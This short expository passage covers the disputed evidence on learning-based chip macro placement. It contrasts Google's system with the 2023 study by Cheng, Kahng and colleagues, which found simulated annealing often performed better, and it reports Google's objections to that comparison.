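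The evidence on chip design is more disputed. Google has used a learning system to arrange the large blocks on several generations of its AI chips. But Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) found in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that simulated annealing generally did better than their reconstruction of Google's method. Google's researchers objected that the comparison left out the system's training on earlier chips and gave it too little computing power. The dispute is about placing blocks, not routing the wires between them, but it shows that simulated annealing can still compete with learned methods on some industrial problems.
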